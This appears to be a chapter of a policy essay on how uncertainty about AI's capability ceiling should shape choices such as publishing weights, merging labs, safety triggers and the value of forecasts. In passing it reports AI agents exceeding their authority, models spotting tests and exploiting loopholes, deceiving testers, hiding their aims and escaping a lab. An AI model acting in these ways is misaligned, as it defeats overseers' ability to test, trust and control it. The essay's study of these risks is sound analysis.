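A no-regret measure still uses money that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on defences that reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in every case, or on alignment research that reduces it by 1 point in the high case and does nothing in the other two. If the high case has a 20% chance, the research reduces the risk by 0.2 points on average, twice as much as the defences. The "no-regret" defences also have the larger possible regret, measured as the risk reduction lost by not choosing the better option. They give up 0.9 points in the high case, while the research gives up 0.1 points in either of the others.

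This comparison leaves out the defences' everyday benefits. Cleaner air would prevent ordinary illness, and better software would stop ordinary criminals. Some defences may be worth paying for because of these benefits alone. Others would be a very expensive way to deal with a few dangerous people or machines. Kokotajlo points out that societies employ police to catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

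Governments could make private owners share the burden of defence. Buterin suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give the owners of data centres and laboratories a reason to improve their security. A small hospital might not be able to afford the improvements or the damages, so it would probably still need public money.

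Government attention and skilled volunteers' time are also scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience requires governments to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They suspect this is one reason governments have neglected resilience. VulnCheck reports that the volunteer maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner, and checking those reports took time they could have spent fixing real flaws.

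## Handling measures that help in one case and harm in another

A promise to let anyone download every new AI model could protect people if AI levels off near the best human experts, but endanger them if it doesn't. By contrast, a hospital's backup generator may help less if AI can become far more intelligent than people, but it still does no harm.

Suppose a measure gains 5 points in the low and middle cases and loses 45 in the high case. If *p* is the probability of the high case, the measure is worth taking only if:

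5(1 − *p*) > 45*p*

This is true only when *p* is below 10%. If the measure did nothing in the high case instead of causing harm, it would be worth taking unless the high case were certain. Doing half of it doesn't solve the problem, since that still does about half the harm. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise is unlikely to work for policies like this, because defences against superintelligence tend to concentrate power, while defences against ordinary misuse tend to spread it.

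### Publishing model weights

Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight models partly because they fear dependence on a few companies. If every bank and hospital used the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as worms did with flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely. These are good reasons in the low case, where a stranger with the model can do roughly what a skilled expert could.

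The danger comes from the number of people who would have the model. Suppose 100,000 people run it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10% a year. In the low case, the disaster might resemble an attack by a competent criminal gang. In the high case, a single disaster could end civilisation, and the developer couldn't take the model back, because developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

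Publishing a model's weights starts to do more harm than good when one user could cause damage that everyone else, using the same model, could neither stop nor repair. That point probably lies in the middle case. AI may reach it sooner in biology than in software, because defenders can use a model to write a patch in hours, but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

Even in the high case, supporters of open weights can make a serious argument that if nobody may publish a superintelligence, the few people who control it will have no equals, whereas many owners could restrain one another. But this works only if defending is about as easy as attacking. Opponents can argue that open weights do harm even in the low case, because a terrorist who wants to release a known virus needs only one expert adviser. The amount of harm depends on what the model adds to information the terrorist could find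 anyway. The laboratory trial with beginners suggests that the models of mid-2025 added little, but later models may add more.

### Competition among developers and regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage competition among AI companies and prefer several regulators to one. In the low case, customers can leave a company that treats them badly, and one regulator's foolish rule affects only part of the industry. In the high case, one careless company or regulator may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

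Suppose each of five regulators independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that needs only one approval and can try all five has about a 41% chance of getting it. If the developer needs all five approvals, the chance is one in 100,000. Several regulators can therefore be much safer than one, as long as developers can't choose between them. But in the low case, requiring all five approvals would block about 41% of harmless models if each regulator also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting one.

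Competition between companies has similar risks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that reckless companies would outgrow careful ones, which might then lower their standards to keep up. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that competition could instead improve safety, because companies may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

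That last condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. Customers can usually tell when a chatbot gives them a wrong train time, but not when a highly capable system is hiding its aims. Competition therefore probably becomes harmful somewhere in the middle case, once customers and rivals can no longer spot dangerous faults in time.

### A single central project

Governments could end the race between western AI companies by merging them into one project. In the low case, the race isn't very dangerous, so the merger would create a powerful monopoly for little benefit. This might suggest that a merger is harmful in the low case and helpful in the high case.

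Forethought doubts that the benefits of a merger are so clear. Pooling the companies' chips could give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow a merged project, and if its purpose was to beat China, politicians might find it hard to stop at the crucial moment. The project would have fewer systems to protect from theft, but thieves would have more reason to target them.

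The danger from concentrated power also grows with the ceiling on AI's intelligence. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, bottlenecks might hold AI back and let competitors soon catch up with the first project, or a large intelligence explosion might turn that project into a de facto world government. Merging projects might therefore do the most harm in the case where it also prevents the most dangerous race.

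Suppose that, in the high case, a merger reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 30% to 20% but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and never happen together, the merger does net harm, because it raises the combined risk from 35% to 40%. If safeguards kept the risk of dictatorship to 10%, the combined risk would fall to 30% and the merger would help. Such safeguards could include letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and forbidding the project from lobbying politicians. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring these rules. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

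The strongest argument for merging AI companies is that it may be impossible to regulate them in time while they compete. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Forethought thinks it is feasible for governments to regulate the race between western projects, but so far governments have refused to slow AI. A merger starts to help only if racing becomes more dangerous than monopoly as AI improves, which may never happen.

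### Leaving problems to a future superintelligence

If a safe superintelligence is coming, people could save effort by leaving other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this sometimes makes sense. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a scientist who searches for drugs by hand today helps patients only until then. But if scientists wait for that AI and it never arrives, patients will have gone without drugs the scientists might have found.

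We can compare the cost of working on a problem now with the loss from leaving it unsolved. If work now would solve it, waiting is better only when:

(1 − *q*) × *L* < *c*

Here *q* is the chance that AI solves the problem in time, *L* is the loss if nobody solves it, and *c* is the cost of solving it now. If the loss is ten times the cost, waiting is better only if *q* is more than 90%. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the high case, a 70% chance that a superintelligence would be aligned, and a 50% chance that it would arrive before the deadline. Multiplying these gives a *q* of only 7%, so people should start now.

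Even in the high case, waiting can fail for several reasons:

- The problem may come first. If a small group uses weaker AI to seize a country, a later superintelligence may simply work for that group.
- Early decisions may last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Institutions may be slow. Superintelligence may not do much to speed up treaty negotiations, and the politicians in office when it arrives may still have years of their terms left.
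- People may lose the incentive to cooperate. Before anyone knows who will win the race, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to share.

People who favour waiting can answer that their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Even in the low case, huge numbers of expert-level AIs could search for drugs or draft laws, and people who start too early may solve the wrong problem. This is a good reply for problems with distant deadlines. Waiting makes sense when AI is likely to solve the particular problem in time, which could happen well before superintelligence for some problems and not at all for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think work on nanotechnology can mostly wait, but work on preventing a seizure of power can't.

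They also suggest work that makes AI useful sooner, such as collecting the data it will need and changing procurement rules that prevent officials from using it. This helps in all three cases, provided the AI is trustworthy.

### Safety measures that let AI grow more powerful before it fails

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that an imperfect safety measure could be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so a bystander shouldn't give it to her.

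Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

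If all four are true, we shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this argument to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

The second premise is much weaker if the damage AI can do has a limit. They acknowledge in a footnote that the argument would then apply only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might kill her. But they think the damage may have no limit, because AI could do even worse things than kill everyone.

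A simple model shows how much the limit matters. Suppose AI's power starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a failure does damage equal to its power. Without a safety measure, AI fails after three years and does 8 units of damage. The measure might prevent the failure completely, but otherwise the failure happens three years later and would do 64 units of damage. The last column shows how likely complete prevention has to be for the measure to reduce the average damage.

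| Maximum damage | Damage in year three | Damage in year six | Chance of complete prevention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | 64 | More than 87.5% |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | More than 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Any chance |

A low ceiling on AI's capability would also limit the damage. In the bottom row, the measure is worth taking even if it cannot prevent the failure, because people get three more years before the disaster. The argument is strongest in the high case, where people could survive an early failure but not a late one.

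Even there, one could reject the argument's first premise because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, safety measures would occasionally fail through bad luck, and later failures would do more damage. But developers can learn from small failures, and the first premise treats a disaster as certain whatever they learn.

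A better objection is that the argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though that makes the terrorist's first successful attack larger. They accept this but reply that AI safety may also affect later disasters, for instance by attracting money that speeds up dangerous AI. That matters less in the low case, because later failures would be no worse than earlier ones and a measure that made failures rarer would reduce the total harm.

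Training away an obvious fault could work like the chalk if it persuades a company to build a much more powerful model while subtler faults remain. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance that fixing the obvious fault won't by itself justify building the next model. The third premise would then be false, because fixing the fault would no longer help AI become more powerful.

### Four ways to handle the reversal

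If planners don't know how intelligent AI can become, they can limit a measure to certain capability levels, choose a reversible version, pair it with something that offsets the harm, or delay it. Open weights illustrate all four options.

**Limiting by capability.** The ceiling affects how capable future models can become, but knowing it would help little in judging how dangerous a finished model is. Promising to publish every model is therefore a bet on the ceiling. Limiting the promise to models below a fixed level of danger avoids that bet. In the example with gains of 5 and losses of 45, a test that blocked four-fifths of dangerous releases would reduce the expected loss in the high case to 9. Publishing would then be worthwhile if the probability of the high case were below about 36%, instead of 10%.

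The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted a limit of this kind in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. If the model matches or beats that one but is behind the global frontier, DeepSeek must analyse whether it crosses any red lines, reduce its risks and approve its release. If the model reaches the frontier, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) adds that models at the lowest level must also pass safety evaluations, and that an ethics committee must approve the release of weights at the upper two.

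The levels depend partly on what other companies have published. If a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model at the middle level could drop to the lowest one without becoming safer. In the high case, a series of such releases could gradually relax the rules for very dangerous models. A fixed test, such as whether the model can guide a beginner through making a virus, would avoid this. It would need a safety margin, because people can train a published model further or give it more computing power.

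**Choosing the reversible form.** A company can offer a model online without publishing its weights, then cut off users who abuse it or withdraw the model. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the safeguards of its online service, since those wouldn't protect a copy running elsewhere. However, online access keeps users dependent on one company, which open weights were meant to prevent.

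**Adding an offsetting measure.** The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting AI companies from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Customers could then run the models themselves, which would partly offset the power the companies gained by cooperating. An offset has to work in the same case as the harm. For example, DNA screening could make it safer to publish an expert-level model, but it would do little to make publishing a superintelligence safe.

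Delaying a model's publication sacrifices little if AI can't become much more intelligent than it is now. If the best models have stopped improving, a model published a year late will still be about as good as any other. If AI can still become much more intelligent, a company could wait until hospitals and power grid operators have fixed the flaws its model can find, instead of waiting for a set number of months. If a model could cause a catastrophe that no defence would stop, the company should never publish it.

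Few of the main parties seem to want either a complete ban on open-weight AI models or no controls at all. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the two companies oppose a complete ban. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for both openness and control, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the country hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing open releases and competition cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would affect only later models, because a government can't recall a model whose weights have already been released.

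The table gives a rough judgement of each of the five measures if taken without any of these precautions. A plus sign means the measure probably helps, a minus sign means it probably does harm, and a question mark means it could do either.

| Measure | Low case | Middle case | High case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of every model | + | ? | − | High in the high case, moderate in the low case because of biological attacks |
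| Competition among developers and regulators | + | ? | − | Moderate, because overlapping regulators could make it safer |
| Merging western AI companies into one project | − | ? | ? | Moderate in the low case, low elsewhere |
| Leaving problems to a future superintelligence | − | − | + for problems that can wait, − for the rest | High for problems with early deadlines, moderate for others |
| Imperfect safety measures | + | + | ? | High in the low case, low in the high case |

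## Deciding when to commit and what further evidence is worth

A government that doesn't know how intelligent AI will become may want to learn more before choosing a safety strategy. Waiting makes sense only if what it learns could change its choice, and if the better choice would still be available afterwards.

### What better evidence is worth

The *value of information* is how much better one expects to choose after learning something than before. We can calculate it from the illustrative scores for the four plans. A planner who knew the case in advance would choose fast deployment in the low case (90 points), the triggered pause in the middle case (70) and the halt in the high case (60). If the three cases have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the expected value is:

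0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 74

Without that knowledge, the best plan is the triggered pause, with an expected value of 68. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 6 points, and on these scores no study of the ceiling could be worth more. Three of those points come from learning that the low case is true, and three from learning that the high case is true. Learning that the middle case is true adds nothing, because the planner would have chosen the triggered pause anyway.

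Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test for the high case is right 80% of the time, whichever case is true. With a 20% prior on the high case, the chance of a true positive is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of a false positive is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A positive result therefore makes the high case only 50% likely. The halt becomes better than the triggered pause at about 54%, so the planner would still choose the triggered pause. The triggered pause is also best after a negative result, so the test is worth nothing because neither result changes the choice.

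If the test is right 90% of the time, the two chances are 0.18 and 0.08, and a report of the high case is right about 69% of the time. The planner should then switch to the halt. This gains 15 points if the report is right, but loses 30 points if the low case is true and 10 if the middle case is. The test is therefore worth:

0.18 × 15 − 0.03 × 30 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.3 points

Now suppose the test takes so long that the halt's score in the high case falls from 60 to 50. Switching would gain only 5 points when the report is right, and the sum becomes 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.5. The planner would do better to ignore the report, so the test is worth nothing again.

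The next table shows that false alarms matter more than the overall accuracy might suggest.

| Chance of detecting the high case if it is true | Chance of a false alarm if it isn't | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 3 |

A test that misses half of all high cases but hardly ever gives a false alarm is worth seven times as much as one that misses none but gives a false alarm one time in five. This is because the triggered pause already offers some protection in the high case, whereas a needless halt gives up a lot.

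### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Waiting can mean losing the chance to act. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, and chips get harder to trace once companies have sold them. Actions can also be hard to reverse. For example, a licensing agency will have staff who want to keep their jobs, and large companies may defend rules that keep smaller rivals out.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), prepared with help from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report itself faced this problem. It used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time could not permanently escape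 human control. Within a year, AI agents had exceeded their authority in several real incidents. None of these put AI permanently beyond human control, so the conclusion may still have been right, but a government relying on it would already have needed an updated assessment.

A simple example shows how the two kinds of mistake compare. Suppose a government gives the high case a 20% chance and will learn in two years whether it is true. A cap on training would lose 2 points a year in the low and middle cases. If the government waits, there is a chance *d* that in the high case it will be too late to impose the cap, which would lose 60 points. Acting now is better if:

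0.2 × *d* × 60 > 0.8 × 2 × *T*

Here *T* is how many years an unnecessary cap would last. If the government repeals the cap as soon as it learns the truth, *T* is 2, and acting now is better when *d* is above about 27%. If it doesn't repeal the cap until the fifth year, *d* has to be above 67% for acting now to be better. If the cap would last ten years, waiting is better even if it is certain to be too late.

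Reducing *T* from five years to two strengthens the argument for acting about as much as doubling the probability of the high case would. An official who wants an early cap might therefore achieve more by giving it a reliable expiry date than by arguing about how intelligent AI can become.

Some rules are also much less burdensome than others if they turn out to be unnecessary. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

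They list 15 such measures, including registers of frontier models, incident reports, records of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted more than half of the measures and Britain only one.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. This doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating such people as a single group. One way to tell whether someone is stalling is to ask which result would change their mind. If none would, waiting for more evidence has no value for their own decision.

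The argument for process rules is strongest for measures like registration, where a mistake means a company fills in an unnecessary form. Independent risk assessments are more of a burden and might delay the release of useful AI. Most of the 15 measures would also reveal little about how intelligent AI can become, which is a more important limitation here. For example, an incident report describes what an existing AI did but gives little indication of how much more capable its successors could become.

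### What would reveal the ceiling

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast uncertainty about an asteroid's path, which better measurements could settle, with the risk of nuclear war, which mostly reflects how unpredictable people are. The limit on AI's intelligence is more like the asteroid's path, since it is a fact about the world that research on AI can help establish, even if nobody has found a good way to measure it. Whether a rival state will obey a pause is more like the risk of war, and research on AI won't settle it.

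Even the first question may stay open for a long time. To see why measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, as Ord warns, let *f*(*A*) be the speed at which capability grows once it has reached level *A*. The time needed to climb from today's level to a higher one is the sum of the times for all the small steps in between:

time = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*)

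Capability explodes in the strict sense, reaching infinity within a finite time, only if this sum stays finite as capability rises without limit. Whether it does depends on *f* at levels no AI has reached.

For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and *f*(*A*) = *A*². It would reach 10 after 0.9 years and infinity after one year. But if *f* changed to 10*A* at level 10, growth would become exponential and capability would never reach infinity. Conversely, if *f*(*A*) were *A* up to level 10 and *A*²/10 after that, capability would grow exponentially for 2.3 years and then reach infinity one year later. In both examples, someone who stopped measuring at level 10 and extended the trend would be wrong.

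The measurements would also have to be extremely precise. There is an explosion if *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.001 but not if *f*(*A*) = *A*^0.999, and real measures of intelligence are far too rough to tell these apart. Ord still thinks it would be some evidence for an explosion if growth were found to speed up more than proportionally. He would also check whether that effect is getting stronger or weaker and how much developers could shorten each round of improvement.

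A distant ceiling is also hard to detect. If growth follows the logistic equation and researchers can't detect a slowdown of less than 10%, they wouldn't notice the ceiling until AI was a tenth as capable as it could become. They might also mistake a temporary shortage of chips or data for the ceiling.

Despite these problems, three kinds of observation should shift a planner's beliefs.

Returns to research effort could show whether progress is getting harder. If a laboratory triples its research effort and progress doubles, then triples it again and progress rises by only a tenth, it may be approaching a limit. The share of research that AI does is not enough to show this because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, that automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Researchers' impressions are also unreliable. In a trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers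 took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Companies hold the best data, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each code change. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share these data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

The time each development cycle takes is easier to measure. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which a computer checks the AI's answers. Cycle times are better evidence of how fast AI will improve than of how far, but they still matter for deciding when to commit because they show how often regulators need to review AI development. An annual review will catch every generation of AI if a cycle takes a year, but will miss most of them if it takes six weeks.

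The third observation is how well AI does when no computer can check its answers, as in management or choosing a direction for research. Sarma and colleagues would watch training runs that cost $10 billion or more, to see whether the models get better at unfamiliar problems, at reasoning about causes and at long projects. Steady improvement would make the low case much harder to defend, while a stall despite the extra computing power would support it. But people have to judge the answers, and although they can probably tell whether AI has reached the level of the best experts, they may not be able to tell how far it has gone beyond them.

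None of these observations is likely to be right 90% of the time by itself, but several weak tests can be useful together. Suppose two independent tests for the high case are each right 80% of the time, and the planner switches to the halt only if both are positive. Together they are worth about 1.4 points, although either one alone is worth nothing. The second test would add little if both relied on the same flawed benchmark, so a different kind of evidence is more useful than another version of the same test.

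### How to write a trigger

A planner can also agree now to act later if certain evidence appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments under which a developer that builds a model with a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. Their stated aim is to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. People who disagree about the ceiling may still agree on such a commitment, because those who expect a low ceiling don't expect the condition ever to be met.

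A usable trigger must specify the test, the tester, the action and the deadline. For instance, a government institute might test every frontier model on 20 secret research projects that each take a skilled team a month. If a model completed ten without help, developers would have two weeks to stop all larger training runs, and they could resume once the institute had approved stated safeguards. "We will slow down if AI becomes dangerous" is not a trigger, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it had.

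The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If the relevant capability doubles every *D* months and people need *R* months to act, the highest safe setting is:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(*R*/*D*)

If capability doubles every four months and states need a year to start a pause, they have to set the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level of capability. But that trigger would also go off if capability could only ever reach a quarter of the dangerous level, in which case no pause would be needed. If states could act within a month, they could set the trigger at 84% of the dangerous level. Practising a quick response therefore reduces false alarms as well as delays.

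Developers know their models best, but they have reasons to avoid finding problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that internal documents about dangers can help the other side in court. An engineer who follows that advice might leave no record of the evidence that should set off the trigger. Outside testers have less reason to overlook problems, but they need access to the model before its release.

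Even an honest tester can miss a danger. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A trigger should therefore also respond to incidents outside the tests, such as a model accessing a network without permission.

Mengesha adds that company triggers usually deal with one kind of danger at a time and may not cover mixed or unclear cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Other fields have ways to handle unclear warnings. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting signs of an outbreak, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents. Similarly, an AI company could be required to report an escaped model within a day, before anyone had agreed on how serious the escape was.

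### What happened to the companies' triggers

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk thresholds, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

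Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

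A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one finish first. But only one company can be in the lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. A trigger that applies to all the companies at once avoids this problem, which is another reason for governments to write one into law.

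Anthropic still delayed its next model in November under the weaker promise, so companies can evidently pause without a trigger. But a trigger lets outsiders predict when a company will pause, and lets rivals plan to pause too.

By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Revisions can improve a policy. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But a company that can rewrite its trigger at any time can also weaken it just before its conditions are met. One remedy would be for stricter rules to take effect immediately and weaker ones after six months.

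Triggers can also fail because people get used to what once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done such things in tests, and the post argues that companies should pause as if they had made the promise. People may have talked themselves out of a sensible precaution, or the imagined trigger may have been a poor one, since a weak model can deceive a tester without being able to do much harm. People who set a trigger could make it easier to tell which by recording the danger they expect it to predict and the evidence that would show they had set it too low.

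If a government doubts that its trigger will work, better forecasts become more valuable. If the trigger fails and the triggered pause scores only 20 in the high case, the test that was right 80% of the time, and worth nothing before, is worth:

0.16 × 40 − 0.06 × 30 − 0.10 × 10 = 3.6 points

A government can wait for strong evidence of a high ceiling on AI intelligence if other states trust its trigger for a halt. If the trigger is likely to fail, the government should fund better forecasts now and be ready to commit to a halt on weaker evidence.
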